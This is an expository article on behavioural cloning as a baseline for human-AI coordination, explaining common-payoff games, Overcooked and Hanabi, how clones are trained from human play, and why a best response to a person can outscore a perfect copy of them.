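# Imitation learning as a baseline for human-AI coordination

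## What it means to coordinate with a human partner

Research on human-AI coordination studies AI systems that work with a person towards a shared goal. The person may be new to the system, make mistakes, and have habits that were absent from its training. Researchers mostly study the problem in small cooperative games, because a game gives the whole team a score. An AI player can learn to copy recorded human play, which is called behavioural cloning. It can also learn to play well with such a copy as its partner, or train with a wide range of simulated partners and use no human data. Researchers have generally expected plain copying to do worst, and they include it in experiments as a baseline, a simple method that a better one should beat.

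### Scores, policies and partners

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, so nobody can gain at another's expense. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-player version in terms of the possible states, the available actions, a rule for how a state and the two players' actions lead to the next state, a reward for each combination of state and actions, a distribution over starting states, and a horizon, the number of steps before play stops.

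A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An agent is a player that follows a policy, and its partner is the other player, either a person or another program. When players see only part of the game, a player's situation is everything that player has observed and done so far. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) defines policies this way for the card game Hanabi.

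Put policy *a* in one seat and policy *b* in the other. The expected team score is

$$J(a,b)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t, x_t, y_t)\right]$$

where *s* is the state at step *t*, *x* and *y* are the actions that the two policies produce there, *R* is the shared reward and *H* is the horizon. The average runs over the starting state, any chance events in the game and the randomness in the two policies. The important feature of *J* is that it takes two arguments. An agent has no score of its own in a common-payoff game, only a score with some particular partner.

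Two cooks meet in a narrow corridor, and each keeps to their own left or their own right. The team earns 1 point if they pass and 0 if they collide. They earn 1 if both always keep left or both always keep right. If one always keeps left and the other always keeps right, they earn 0, even though each policy would earn 1 with a partner who also followed it.

The best response to a partner *b* is the policy *a* that maximises the expected team score *J(a, b)*. If the partner is a cook who keeps left 70% of the time, the best response is to always keep left, which gives an expected score of 0.7, compared with 0.3 for always keeping right.

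Reinforcement learning is the usual way to search for a best response when a game is too large to solve by hand. The agent plays many games, and a training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward and lowers the probability of the others. This requires only a reward, not examples of correct moves. If the partner's policy stays fixed throughout training, the partner is effectively part of the environment, and the agent gradually moves towards a best response to that policy.

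In self-play the partner is a copy of the agent, so training raises *J(a, a)*. In the corridor, self-play will end with two copies that both keep left or both keep right, depending on chance in the early games. Either way the training score is a perfect 1, but that score doesn't measure how well the agent will do with a person who keeps to the other side.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

Much of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two players control chefs on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each delivered soup earns the team 20 points. At each step, each player can move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact", which does whatever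 the tile in front of the chef allows, such as picking up an onion or setting one down on a counter. Dispensers provide unlimited onions and dishes. Carroll and colleagues scored their agents over 400 steps, so a score of 200 means the team delivered ten soups.

The floor plan determines what kind of coordination the game requires. In Cramped Room, the chefs mainly have to avoid bumping into each other. In Forced Coordination, neither chef can serve a soup alone, so one must hand ingredients to the other. In Counter Circuit, the efficient plan is to pass onions across a central counter instead of walking around it, though few newcomers would find this plan at once. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study coordination with unfamiliar partners.

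Both players can see the whole kitchen, so each is uncertain only about what the other will do next. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a person who stands near the dish dispenser and a finished soup, while the AI faces a pot that still needs an onion. Given the layout, the person should ideally fetch the onion while the AI delivers the soup. But the person seems about to pick up a plate. An AI that assumes an ideal partner will also go for a plate, leaving the pot unfilled.

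In Hanabi, the players lack information about the cards too. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed this cooperative card game for two to five players as a test for AI. The 50-card deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own.

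On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards of that kind in another player's hand. Each hint uses one of the team's eight information tokens, and a discard recovers one. If a played card is not the next one its stack needs, the team loses one of its three lives. Every card on a stack is worth a point, for a maximum of 25, but a team that makes its third mistake scores zero. Bard and colleagues note that many earlier studies instead counted the cards played before the third mistake, so a team that placed 24 cards and then lost its last life would score 24 rather than 0. *The Convention Gap* (2026) records both figures for its games between AI players.

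Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Players make up for this by considering why a partner chose one hint over another. If a player learns that they hold one red card when the red 1 would be useful, they may reasonably play it, since their partner had little other reason to mention it. Such regularities, which give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect, are called conventions.

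*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measures how much people rely on conventions. In 425 games from hanab.live, the cards people played failed about 26 percentage points less often than one would expect from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. Some of that difference arises simply because partners try to hint at playable cards, which requires no convention. The figure also doesn't describe beginners, because the site's players teach one another a published system. But it gives an idea of how much a newcomer who reads hints literally would miss.

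Agents in self-play also develop conventions, but nothing makes these resemble human ones. Carroll and colleagues cite Hanabi agents that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. This works well between two copies of the same agent, but a human partner would take the hint "red" to be about red cards.

### What a partner's mistake costs

Self-play had already produced programs that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games, although the programs never played humans in training. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why coordinating with humans is different. In each tree, first the AI and then the human chooses left or right.

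The competitive tree is a zero-sum game, where whatever the AI gains the human loses. The AI plans for the worst case. If it goes left, the human's best reply is also left, which leaves the AI with less than 3. If it goes right, the human's best reply leaves it with 3. So the AI goes right and expects 3. The human then mistakenly goes right too, and the AI receives 7.

In the cooperative tree, both players receive the same number. The highest is 8, which they reach if the AI goes left and the human goes right. The AI goes left, assuming the human will see this too. But the human mistakenly goes left, and both receive 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

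The AI's error about the human is the same in the two cases. It planned for a player who makes no mistakes and met one who does. The error has opposite effects because of what the planned figure represents. In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy chosen for the best worst case comes with a guarantee: no opponent, however clever or clumsy, can push the expected reward below the planned amount. The 3 is a floor. In a common-payoff game, suppose that *a\** and *b\** together achieve the highest score possible. Then for every other partner *b*,

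$$J(a^*,b)\le J(a^*,b^*)$$

because no pair of policies beats the best pair. The 8 is a ceiling, and any surprise from the partner can only leave the score where it was or lower it. Nothing in the definition limits how far it may fall.

An equilibrium is a combination of policies from which no single player gains by deviating. Bard and colleagues point out that two opponents in a zero-sum game lose nothing by each playing their part of a different equilibrium, whereas Hanabi players who do so may fail completely. The two cooks in the corridor fail in the same way.

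Only part of the drop from 8 to 1 comes from the AI's mistaken belief. The human was going to go left, so the AI could not have earned 8 whatever it believed. Its mistake lost it the difference between the most it could have earned by going right and the 1 it got. In general, the loss from misjudging a person with policy *h* is the best achievable *J(a, h)* minus the *J(a, h)* that the agent actually earns. The rest of the shortfall comes from the person's own play, and no agent could recover it. Carroll and colleagues built this distinction into their simulations by training a "gold standard" agent directly on the partner it would face in the test.

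A wrong belief can also hurt an AI in competition, since an AI that foresaw the blunder might have got more than 7. But in competition the AI is still guaranteed 7, whereas in cooperation the team scores less than it expected. The payoffs in the trees were chosen to illustrate this, so the trees show that such a loss can happen, but experiments are needed to measure how large it usually is.

### The expectation, and the three jobs of a clone

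If the problem is a wrong belief about people, human data is the obvious remedy, and there is more than one way to use it. In the introduction to their published paper, Carroll and colleagues hypothesize that agents trained to play well with other AI agents will do much worse with humans, and that bringing human data or models into training will help significantly. Vitalab, a site that publishes notes on research papers, attributes three hypotheses to the paper, and the third addresses imitation more explicitly. It predicts that, with a human partner, a human-aware agent will outperform an agent trained by imitation. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, use "human-aware" for agents that trained with a cloned human.

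Write *c* for the clone, *h* for the person and BR(*c*) for the best response to the clone. The expectation is then

$$J(\mathrm{BR}(c),h) > J(c,h).$$

On the left, the clone is only the practice partner for a different policy, which then plays with the person, while on the right the clone itself plays. Treating the person as a fixed policy *h* is a simplification, because people learn as they play. Carroll and colleagues watched players learn an agent's habits within a single episode and work around them.

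A clone can also take the person's place in the test, which makes three jobs in all.

| Job of the clone | Who plays in the scored game | Name in Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's own policy | The clone, with a person or a stand-in | BC, the "imitation agent" |
| Training partner | An agent that practised with the clone, with a person or a stand-in | BC again; the agent that results is PPO_BC |
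| Test partner | Any agent under test, with the clone as the stand-in | H_Proxy |

The expectation concerns the first job. This is easy to miss, partly because Carroll and colleagues use one model, under one name, for the first two jobs. In comments that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, a reviewer was unsure what the imitation condition was. The reviewer wrote that if it meant an agent that simply acts as a human would, it seemed an inappropriate baseline, since the AI's task was to collaborate with a human and not to act like one. The reviewer also found the names BC and H_Proxy misleading because both were behavioural clones. Carroll and colleagues replied, in a response also posted by NeurIPS, that they had heard people suggest, though less often than self-play, that an AI might collaborate well just by imitating the human.

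Including the imitation agent in the comparison was right. Acting like a person and working well with one are different aims, but whether that difference affects the score has to be measured, and leaving the agent out would have meant assuming the answer. In the simulations, the imitation agent scored below the agent that had practised with a clone and above the self-play agents.

Those simulations used clones in both seats. Carroll and colleagues split their human recordings in two and trained BC on one part and H_Proxy on the other, so that the test partner would not be the model that the agents had trained with. For imitation, they therefore measured *J(c, p)*, where *p* is the human proxy, and the result applies to people only so far as *p* plays like one. The use of clones in place of costly human testers has since spread, and Fukushima and Puphal trace it to Carroll and colleagues'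 paper. Dizdarević and colleagues build their Hanabi test partners from clones, which they then strengthen with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues test their Overcooked agents with both a cloned proxy and 73 people.

A clone may play too poorly to be a good teammate and still resemble people closely enough to be worth practising with, so success in one role is weak evidence about the other. Progress in imitation also does not by itself count against the expectation. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) presents MIMIC, an imitation method that also models a player's inner speech, and reports a team reward of about 152 in Cramped Room, compared with about 116 for ordinary behavioural cloning. Both figures are for methods of copying people, each paired with a human proxy.

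## How a behavioural clone is trained from human play

A behavioural clone is trained the same way whatever role it will play. Researchers record people playing, then fit a model that predicts each player's next action from the current situation. The method Carroll and colleagues used for Overcooked in 2019 is a useful example because several later studies reused their recordings or their way of describing the kitchen.

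### From recorded games to training examples

Carroll and colleagues (2019) recruited pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded them playing together in five kitchens. A full record ran for about 1,200 time steps, or roughly three minutes of play according to *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022), which later used the same recordings. Carroll and colleagues discarded records that stopped early and those in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could score alone. In Cramped Room the cut-off was 220 points, or 11 soups. This left 76 joint records, less than four hours of play in total. Of these, 17 came from Asymmetric Advantages, 16 each from Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, 15 from Counter Circuit and 12 from Forced Coordination.

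A joint record lists the state of the kitchen and both players' actions at every step. A clone controls only one chef, so each joint record becomes two single-player records, each pairing the same states with one player's actions. This doubles the number of examples to about 36,000 per kitchen, but not the amount of information, since both halves come from the same game. Each single-player record includes the partner only as part of the state, which gives their position and any object they are holding.

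Splitting the data between the clone and the human proxy left each model with around 18,000 examples. The team held back 15% of these to check the fit.

The next step is to turn each state into numbers. Carroll and colleagues designed 64 features by hand. Most give the position, relative to each player, of the other player and of the nearest onion, dish, soup, dispenser, serving area and pot, with separate entries for empty, part-filled, cooking and ready pots. Others record which way the player faces, whether there is an empty counter beside them and where they stand in the kitchen. The study's reinforcement-learning agents instead received a complete description of the state, as a stack of 20 grids the size of the kitchen. Those agents could generate as much play as they needed, whereas the clones had only a small, fixed set of human games to learn from. Relative positions help a clone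 learn from limited data because "the nearest onion is two squares to the left" means the same thing anywhere in the kitchen.

In a TU Delft bachelor's thesis, *Improvements in Imitation Learning for Overcooked*, Niemantsverdriet (2023) repeated the training with 96 features and then with two reduced sets of 50 and 54, which omitted most of the information about the partner. Neither reduced set significantly improved the clone. The set of 54, which added what the partner was holding, scored slightly but consistently higher than the set of 50, so the clone made at least some use of information about its partner.

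### Fitting the model and choosing one

There are six possible actions at each step, so predicting the next one is an ordinary classification problem. The model takes in the encoded state *s* and outputs a probability for each action *a*. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the *N* recorded examples:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

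Each term is small when the model gives the person's action a high probability, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A model that gives all six actions equal probability has a loss of log 6, about 1.79.

If the data contain ten identical encounters between the two cooks in the corridor, and people kept left seven times and right three times, a model that predicts 50% left has a loss of 0.69. One that predicts 99% left has a loss of 1.39, because it gave the three moves to the right a probability of only 1%. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model predicts exactly 70% left. Cross-entropy therefore pushes a clone to reproduce the frequencies in its data. The formula doesn't include the game's score, so whether the cooks get past each other doesn't affect the loss.

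The 2019 network had two hidden layers of 64 units and fewer than 9,000 parameters. Training took 90 to 120 passes through the data, depending on the kitchen.

When Carroll and colleagues let the fitted models play, the models sometimes got stuck, for instance when two chefs kept walking into each other. A model that uses only the current state is prone to this because, if an action leaves the state unchanged, the model produces the same probabilities at the next step, and a highly probable action will repeat. The team added a rule by hand that makes the clone take a random action after three steps in the same position. As far as they could tell, this had little other effect on its play. Laidlaw and Dragan used nearly the same cloning procedure without this rule.

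Finally, the team picked one version of each clone by hand from five training runs with different random starting points. They chose versions so that the human proxy would score slightly higher than the clone used as an agent. They reasoned that a clone usually plays a little worse than the person it copies, and the proxy was standing in for the person. Any comparison that includes the imitation agent therefore uses a clone that was deliberately chosen to be slightly weaker, and PPO_BC learned from that clone too.

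### Why cloning became the default

Carroll and colleagues also tried generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other. One plays the game, and the other, the discriminator, estimates whether play came from a person or from the first network. Reinforcement learning rewards the player for producing play that the discriminator classifies as human. In principle, GAIL has an advantage over cloning because the player practises in the situations its own actions lead to. But the clones performed better in preliminary experiments, for which the paper gives no figures, and the team used cloning from then on. Laidlaw and Dragan later found that GAIL predicted recorded players about as well as cloning or slightly worse. Their GAIL model used the raw game state as input, which also made cloning slightly worse. The case against GAIL in Overcooked is therefore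 fairly weak, but cloning takes much less work and gives similar results.

Behavioural cloning is convenient partly because it can run entirely on stored records. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* gives simplicity, efficiency and this offline training as its reasons for building on cloning. Training requires neither a simulation of the game nor a reward function, which Niemantsverdriet notes can be too complex to specify by hand for a task like driving. Overcooked does have a score, which the 2019 team used to filter the records and to choose among the finished models.

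Most of the effort in training a behavioural clone goes into the human data. Laidlaw and Dragan describe a lengthy process of collecting data, cleaning it and engineering features. A clone fitted to one kitchen layout may be of no use in another.

Cloning also picks up human conventions without anyone having to identify them first. In Asymmetric Advantages, people fill both pots, while the self-play agents that Carroll and colleagues trained used only the top one. A clone learns to use both because the people in its data did. Prediction results suggest that such conventions matter a good deal. Laidlaw and Dragan tested several models on recorded human games in three kitchens, and a self-play policy predicted people's actions no better than random guessing in any of them, while the clone did far better. Carroll and colleagues also found that clones predicted people better than self-play agents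 did when the people were playing with an AI, although the clones had learned only from people playing with each other.

### What the fitted model leaves out

The clone in the corridor keeps left 70% of the time. Its data could have come from ten people who each keep left 70% of the time, or from seven who always keep left and three who always keep right. Once pooled, the two groups' records are identical, so they produce the same clone. In the second case, the clone behaves like none of the ten people, because it switches sides from one corridor to the next 42% of the time and they never switch. Two copies of it pass each other in only 58% of encounters.

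The clone also has no memory, because the formula conditions only on the current state. It therefore cannot get used to another player during a game, as people do. Anyone who has watched a cook keep left four times will expect left the fifth time, but the clone's prediction for its own next action, or anyone else's, stays at 70%.

Niemantsverdriet tried to fix this by giving clones some history. Two of them received both players' actions over the previous five steps, and they did considerably worse than the standard clone when paired with a self-play agent and with a hand-scripted agent. A third clone, which received the whole previous state and each player's last action, came close to the standard one without beating it. His explanation is that the partner's past actions in the training data always came from a human, so the clones learned patterns that did not hold with an unfamiliar partner.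 That is plausible, but he also trained the clones with history for 50% to 150% more passes over the same small dataset, which could have caused overfitting by itself. Five steps of history, in a game of several hundred, may also help a clone finish a movement it has begun but are too few to reveal much about a partner's habits.

Clones often score below the people they copy. Carroll and colleagues paired each of their 2019 clones with a copy of itself. In the first three kitchens, most performed about as well as an average person, but in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit they scored significantly lower. Niemantsverdriet repeated the procedure and found the same weakness in those two kitchens, which demand the most joint strategy and also had the fewest records. A clone's small mistakes can also lead it into situations missing from the records, where its predictions are even worse.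 In *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022), Yang, Carroll and Dragan describe underperformance as a common problem with cloned models of people and suspect that a shortage of data is part of the cause.

### Starting from a competent player

A neural network normally begins training with random weights, so a clone has to learn from human records that onions go in pots before it can learn how people differ from a perfect cook. Yang and colleagues instead first train an agent in self-play across small kitchens with about 10 trillion possible layouts. They then copy its weights into the clone and continue training on human data with the usual cross-entropy loss. They call this starting point an Optimal Behavior Prior. It rests on the modest assumption that people play closer to optimally than to randomly. In a second version, they train only the last layer of the network on the human data.

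The test was harder than the one in 2019 because a single clone had to play in kitchens absent from its training data, and its input was the full game state of 910 numbers instead of a few dozen hand-made features. The training data consisted of 32,000 time steps across 40 layouts. A simulated human generated all of it, which let the team compare each clone with a known target.

| Clone | Loss on the test kitchens | Result when playing with a copy of itself |
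|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 1.60 | No soup delivered in any of the five kitchens |
| Optimal Behavior Prior | 1.70 | Much closer to the simulated human's score |
| Optimal Behavior Prior, only the last layer trained | 1.61 | Similar, with higher scores in the harder kitchens |

The clone that never delivered a soup had the lowest loss. Yang and colleagues traced this to waiting. Overcooked runs fast, and real players do nothing on roughly half of all steps. The plain clone had lowered its loss mainly by giving too much probability to "wait". Choosing a clone by its loss alone could therefore easily lead to one that can't cook. The simulated human waits at least half the time by design, so a rule that ignores the kitchen and always predicts 50% for waiting and 10% for each other action should have a loss of about 1.50 or less, which is lower than the losses of all three clones.

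Agents trained as best responses to the improved clones earned the highest scores with the simulated human in almost every test kitchen, though sometimes by slim margins. The best response to the plain clone did worse than self-play.

How far this carries over to people is uncertain. The simulated human in the main results chooses the nearest useful task, plans a route and follows it, pausing at random. A prior based on optimal play suits such a competent planner very well. Yang and colleagues report similar preliminary results with two noisier simulated humans, but did not test any real people.

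### A prior over whole policies

Laidlaw and Dragan address both the shortage of data and the lack of memory. They start from Boltzmann rationality, a standard model in which the probability of a course of action rises exponentially with its reward. Suppose a person can walk to work by route A, B or C, with rewards of 4, 5 and 1. The model gives route B, the best one, a probability of 72%. If the person then takes route A four days in a row, the model still gives B a 72% probability on the fifth day, because it treats each departure from the best route as an independent random error.

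Their alternative, the Boltzmann Policy Distribution, applies the same exponential rule to entire policies:

$$p(\pi)\propto \exp\{\beta\,J(\pi,\pi)\}$$

Here *J* is the expected team score when the same policy plays both seats, and β sets how strongly the distribution favours high-scoring policies. This is how they apply the idea to Overcooked. They also weight the distribution towards policies that act consistently in a given state. Before the game, the distribution is a prior over the players one might meet. Each action the person takes then raises the probability of policies that would have produced it, by Bayes' rule, so a stable habit is evidence about the person even when it is a poor one. After four days of route A, the model gives route A a probability of 73% on the fifth.

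There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train one network that takes the state and a vector of 1,000 random numbers. Each setting of the vector makes the network behave as a different policy. They reward the network for producing policies that score well and differ from one another. They then draw 50,000 policies, play out a game with each, and train a transformer (a network suited to sequences) to predict the next action from the game so far.

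The prior uses no human data, so the method learns about a person only from the game in progress, which lasts less than three minutes. On the recorded human games in three kitchens, its predictions were nearly as good as those of a clone trained on separate human data from the same kitchen, while Boltzmann rationality did no better than chance. A version with no knowledge of the reward, which started from random policies, also seemed to predict about as well as the clone, but no longer did once Laidlaw and Dragan removed the steps on which people did nothing. On the remaining steps, the full method was still only slightly less accurate than the clone.

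The policy distribution was less impressive as a source of practice partners. Agents trained with policies drawn from it did better with a human proxy than agents based on Boltzmann rationality, and nearly as well as agents trained with a clone. Giving the agents a memory of their partner's actions made little difference, which is surprising because they were designed to adapt to the partner. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory are hard to train. The method also lacks one of cloning's main attractions, because someone has to supply the reward function.

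### Cloning varied players in 2025 and 2026

Neither remedy uses recordings to model how people differ from one another. In 2019 Carroll and colleagues had already suggested fitting separate models to different people and then, during play, choosing the model that best matches the current partner. Their own data would hardly be enough for this, because one player's record has about 1,200 steps, a fifteenth of what each ordinary clone was trained on.

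Some recent work keeps everyone's records together and adds a hidden variable to account for the differences. In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, the hidden variable is a short stretch of inner speech, *m*, and the clone's policy becomes

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\int p(a\mid s,m)\,p(m\mid s)\,dm$$

In the corridor, *m* might be "keep left". The clone draws an *m* and acts on it for a fixed number of steps before drawing again, so it can keep to one side for a while and still match the overall 70%. A vision-language model, which describes images in words, supplies the descriptions used in training, and a second network learns to generate inner speech from the clone's recent states and actions. A designer can also steer the clone towards a particular style by typing in a description. On a set of robot-manipulation tasks, the method's behaviour was more varied and closer to the human demonstrations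 than that of earlier cloning methods. Its gains in Overcooked were measured with human proxies as partners, so they do not show whether people would find such a clone easier to work with.

*Socratic* (2025), an AI coach for human teams, uses a similar structure. It learns a model of the team by imitation and treats each member's intent as the hidden variable. It takes more human labour because an annotator labels the intent in some of the records.

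All of this assumes that the records contain enough information to tell players apart. *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (2026) examines whether it is possible to identify which policy produced each episode when the episodes are unlabelled. It notes that earlier work on modelling partners usually measured prediction or control instead. In one of its harder tests, with a simulated walking robot, similar actions occurred in states that looked unrelated, which made it difficult to identify the policy from the states alone.

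Researchers still routinely use the ordinary clone. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) trains its agent with 16 varied self-play partners, then reports the agent's scores with a behavioural clone in the same five kitchens from 2019. It also tests the agent with human participants.

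## Why copying a human differs from answering one

More data, a memory and a better starting point would bring a clone closer to the people it copies. But even a perfect clone, whose policy is identical to the person's policy *h*, can be a worse teammate than a policy that looks nothing like human play. Cloning searches for the policy that makes the recorded human actions most likely, while the team needs the policy that scores highest with the person.

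### Why a perfect copy can fall short

The two searches are

$$\text{copying: } \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim h}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{answering: } \max_\pi\ J(\pi,h)$$

With unlimited data, the policy *h* itself achieves the first maximum. A best response to *h* achieves the second. Since *h* is one of the policies that the AI could adopt,

$$J(h,h)\le \max_\pi J(\pi,h)$$

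because the largest value in a set is at least as large as any other value in it. The only condition is that the AI can see and do whatever the person could in the same seat. In a kitchen whose two sides differ, such as Asymmetric Advantages, *h* also has to describe how the person would play the AI's side.

The left-hand side is the score of two people who both play *h*, so a perfect clone helps the team only as much as another person of the same kind would.

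The two sides are equal exactly when *h* is a best response to itself, which means that two people who play it are in equilibrium. Otherwise, the difference is the most that one of them could add to the team's score by changing policy while the other keeps playing *h*. Its size depends on the task and the person.

### Two cooks and two pots

Suppose a kitchen has two pots. A person goes to the left pot in 70% of rounds and the right pot in the other 30%. The AI chooses a pot at the same time, without seeing the person's choice.

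Suppose a person uses the left pot in 70% of rounds and the right pot in the other 30%, and the team scores only when the two players use different pots. A copy that chooses independently with the same probabilities will score with the person in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of rounds. An agent that always goes right will score in 70%.

If the two must use the same pot, the task has the same structure as the corridor. The copy succeeds in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of rounds, and an agent that always goes left succeeds in 70%. Copying lowers the team's success rate even here, because the copy varies its choices as much as the person does, but independently of them.

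The cost depends on how regular the person is:

| How often the person goes left | Different pots: copy | Different pots: best response | Same pot: copy | Same pot: best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 42% | 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 90% | 18% | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As the person's habit becomes firmer, copying works better when the cooks must match and worse when they must split up. In the matching task, copying succeeds at most 12.5 percentage points less often than the best response, and this gap is largest when the person goes left 75% of the time. In the splitting task, a person who always goes left is the easiest partner to answer, but the copy fails every time because it also always goes left.

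The equality does not guarantee that the team does well. In the first row, the person chooses at random, and the copy is as good as any policy, but the team still fails half the time.

A best response to a person can be a very poor imitation of that person. The agent that always goes right gives zero probability to 70% of the person's moves, so its cross-entropy loss is infinite. Anyone choosing the policy that best predicts people would reject this agent first.

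### What a clone can see

Overcooked players can see the kitchen when they choose what to do, and the clones that Carroll and colleagues trained receive the other player's position and how full each pot is as input. If people tend to use whichever pot is free, a clone can learn to do that too, so copying can reproduce a division of labour as well as a habit.

Suppose the two cooks now take turns choosing first, and a person who chooses second takes the free pot 90% of the time. A copy of this person succeeds in 90% of rounds. The best response always takes the free pot when it chooses second, but it can't prevent the person's lapses when it chooses first, so it succeeds in 95% of rounds. The gap between the copy and the best response is now 5 points, down from 28.

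It is less certain how much of this a real clone learns. Niemantsverdriet's results suggest that clones make some use of information about the partner, though apparently not much.

Much of the remaining gap in a real kitchen may have little to do with coordination. A perfect clone would stand still about half the time, as people do, while an agent trained to maximize the score would keep cooking.

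Some of it does involve coordination. In Coordination Ring, people have no fixed preference for going clockwise or anticlockwise. Carroll and colleagues noticed that their agent trained with a clone took the shorter route when carrying a plate to fetch soup, even with a person in the way, but tended to fit in with the person's route when carrying onions. Nothing in the imitation loss rewards a player for working out when it is worth keeping to its own route. Carroll and colleagues present these observations as speculation and did not measure how much this behaviour contributed to the score.

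### Answering the wrong person

The inequality compares a perfect copy of the human with a perfect answer to the human, but a designer can build only an imperfect clone *c* and a best response to that clone. The inequality doesn't guarantee that *J*(BR(*c*), *h*) is higher than *J*(*c*, *h*).

Suppose the cooks must use different pots, and the person goes left 55% of the time, but a clone fitted to a small sample of their play goes left only 45% of the time. The best response to this clone is to always go left, which succeeds with the real person in 45% of rounds. The clone itself succeeds in 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55 = 50.5%. The best response always takes the pot the clone uses less, so an error of ten points was enough to send it to the wrong one. The clone divides its choices between the pots, so the error does it little harm. With the original person, who goes left 70% of the time, the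 clone would have to be wrong by more than 20 points to send the best response to the wrong pot.

In comments NeurIPS published with the 2019 paper, one reviewer found it theoretically unsurprising that training with a faithful human model should beat self-play, because training with the wrong kind of collaborator is like training with the wrong rules for how the game moves from one state to the next. Training with a poor clone has the same problem. Carroll and colleagues also built an agent that planned ahead using a model of its partner. When paired with the human proxy, it worked well if that model was the proxy's exact policy, but got stuck in loops if the model was the clone. Yang and colleagues' plain clone mostly waited, and the best response to it did worse than self-play.

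So the case for answering a human rather than copying one is strongest when people have pronounced habits and the clone reproduces them accurately. If the clone's accuracy is doubtful, a plain imitation may be the safer teammate.

### Is imitation a fair baseline?

A NeurIPS reviewer questioned the imitation agent because acting like a person differs from working with one. Carroll and colleagues replied only that people do propose imitation as a way to collaborate.

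The inequality gives a stronger reason to use imitation as a baseline. A perfect copy of a person earns *J*(*h*, *h*), the score two people would get together, and anyone deciding whether to replace a human teammate with an AI would want to know whether the AI can beat that score.

The reviewer did not raise the point again. In a note added after the reply, the reviewer accepted the argument that the paper is valuable alongside earlier work on modelling people, and welcomed an extra experiment with a human model that makes random errors. The published paper kept the imitation agent.

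Carroll and colleagues tested that agent only with the human proxy. Their 60 human participants each played with an agent trained by self-play, in a population of other agents, or with a clone. For real people, the claim that answering beats copying therefore rests on an inference:

$$J(\mathrm{BR}(c),h) > J(h,h) \ge J(c,h)$$

The first step is a measurement. The agent trained with a clone significantly outscored pairs of people, but only in some cases. The second step is an assumption. Carroll and colleagues argue that an imitator typically cannot outperform the demonstrator it learned from.

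The word "typically" matters because a flawed clone can do better than a perfect one. If the cooks must use the same pot and the person goes left 70% of the time, a clone that exaggerates this habit by always going left succeeds in 70% of rounds, while a perfect clone succeeds in 58%. If they must use different pots, the same flaw lowers the clone's success from 42% to 30%. Still, clones in Overcooked have often scored below the people they copy, so the assumption is reasonable for that game.

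Vitalab considers the evidence on this hypothesis inconclusive because the agent trained with a clone beat teams of humans in only 5 of 10 configurations. Beating human teams is a stricter test than the hypothesis needs, because if a clone plays worse than a person, an agent could lose to a human team and still be a better partner than the clone. Vitalab's caution is still fair, since nobody in the study had played with the clone.

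### Where copying picks the right convention

If everyone in a country drives on the left, no driver gains by switching to the right. The best response to *h* is then *h*, so copying is optimal. Self-play is risky here because it may settle on driving on the right.

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) studies an agent that has to join a group with a settled convention, defined as one of several possible equilibria in a coordination game. The agent can practise in a simulation and has a record of situations and actions from the group, but the record is too small for cloning to produce a competent player. If the group is playing an equilibrium, though, the agent needs only enough data to tell which one, and a game usually has far fewer equilibria than policies.

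In a very small game, the agent could list all the equilibria and keep the one that makes *D* most likely. This is intractable in larger games, so Lerer and Peysakhovich use the data to steer self-play instead. In the corridor, for example, two simulated cooks start with random habits and take turns switching to the best response to the other. Whichever side the first cook keeps to, the second does the same, and both stay there. The starting points that lead to a convention are its basin of attraction, and here each convention's basin contains half of them. If the designer has seen one person keep left and sets the first cook's starting habit to match, every run ends on the left.

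Lerer and Peysakhovich prove more generally that starting from the observed actions never shrinks the basin of attraction of the group's convention, and that there is always some observation that enlarges it. The proof covers games in which this back-and-forth always settles down, and in which a player who moves closer to a convention also draws the other's best response closer to it. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), a later paper on the same problem, goes further than the theorem by stating that starting from such data can only improve the chance of learning the desired policy.

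Holding the simulated players to the recorded actions throughout training can go wrong, though it might seem simpler. Lerer and Peysakhovich give a small example in which five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who made the same choice. Everyone choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing B. If a designer forces one player to choose A, it also becomes stable for the other four to choose B, an outcome that the real group would never settle on.

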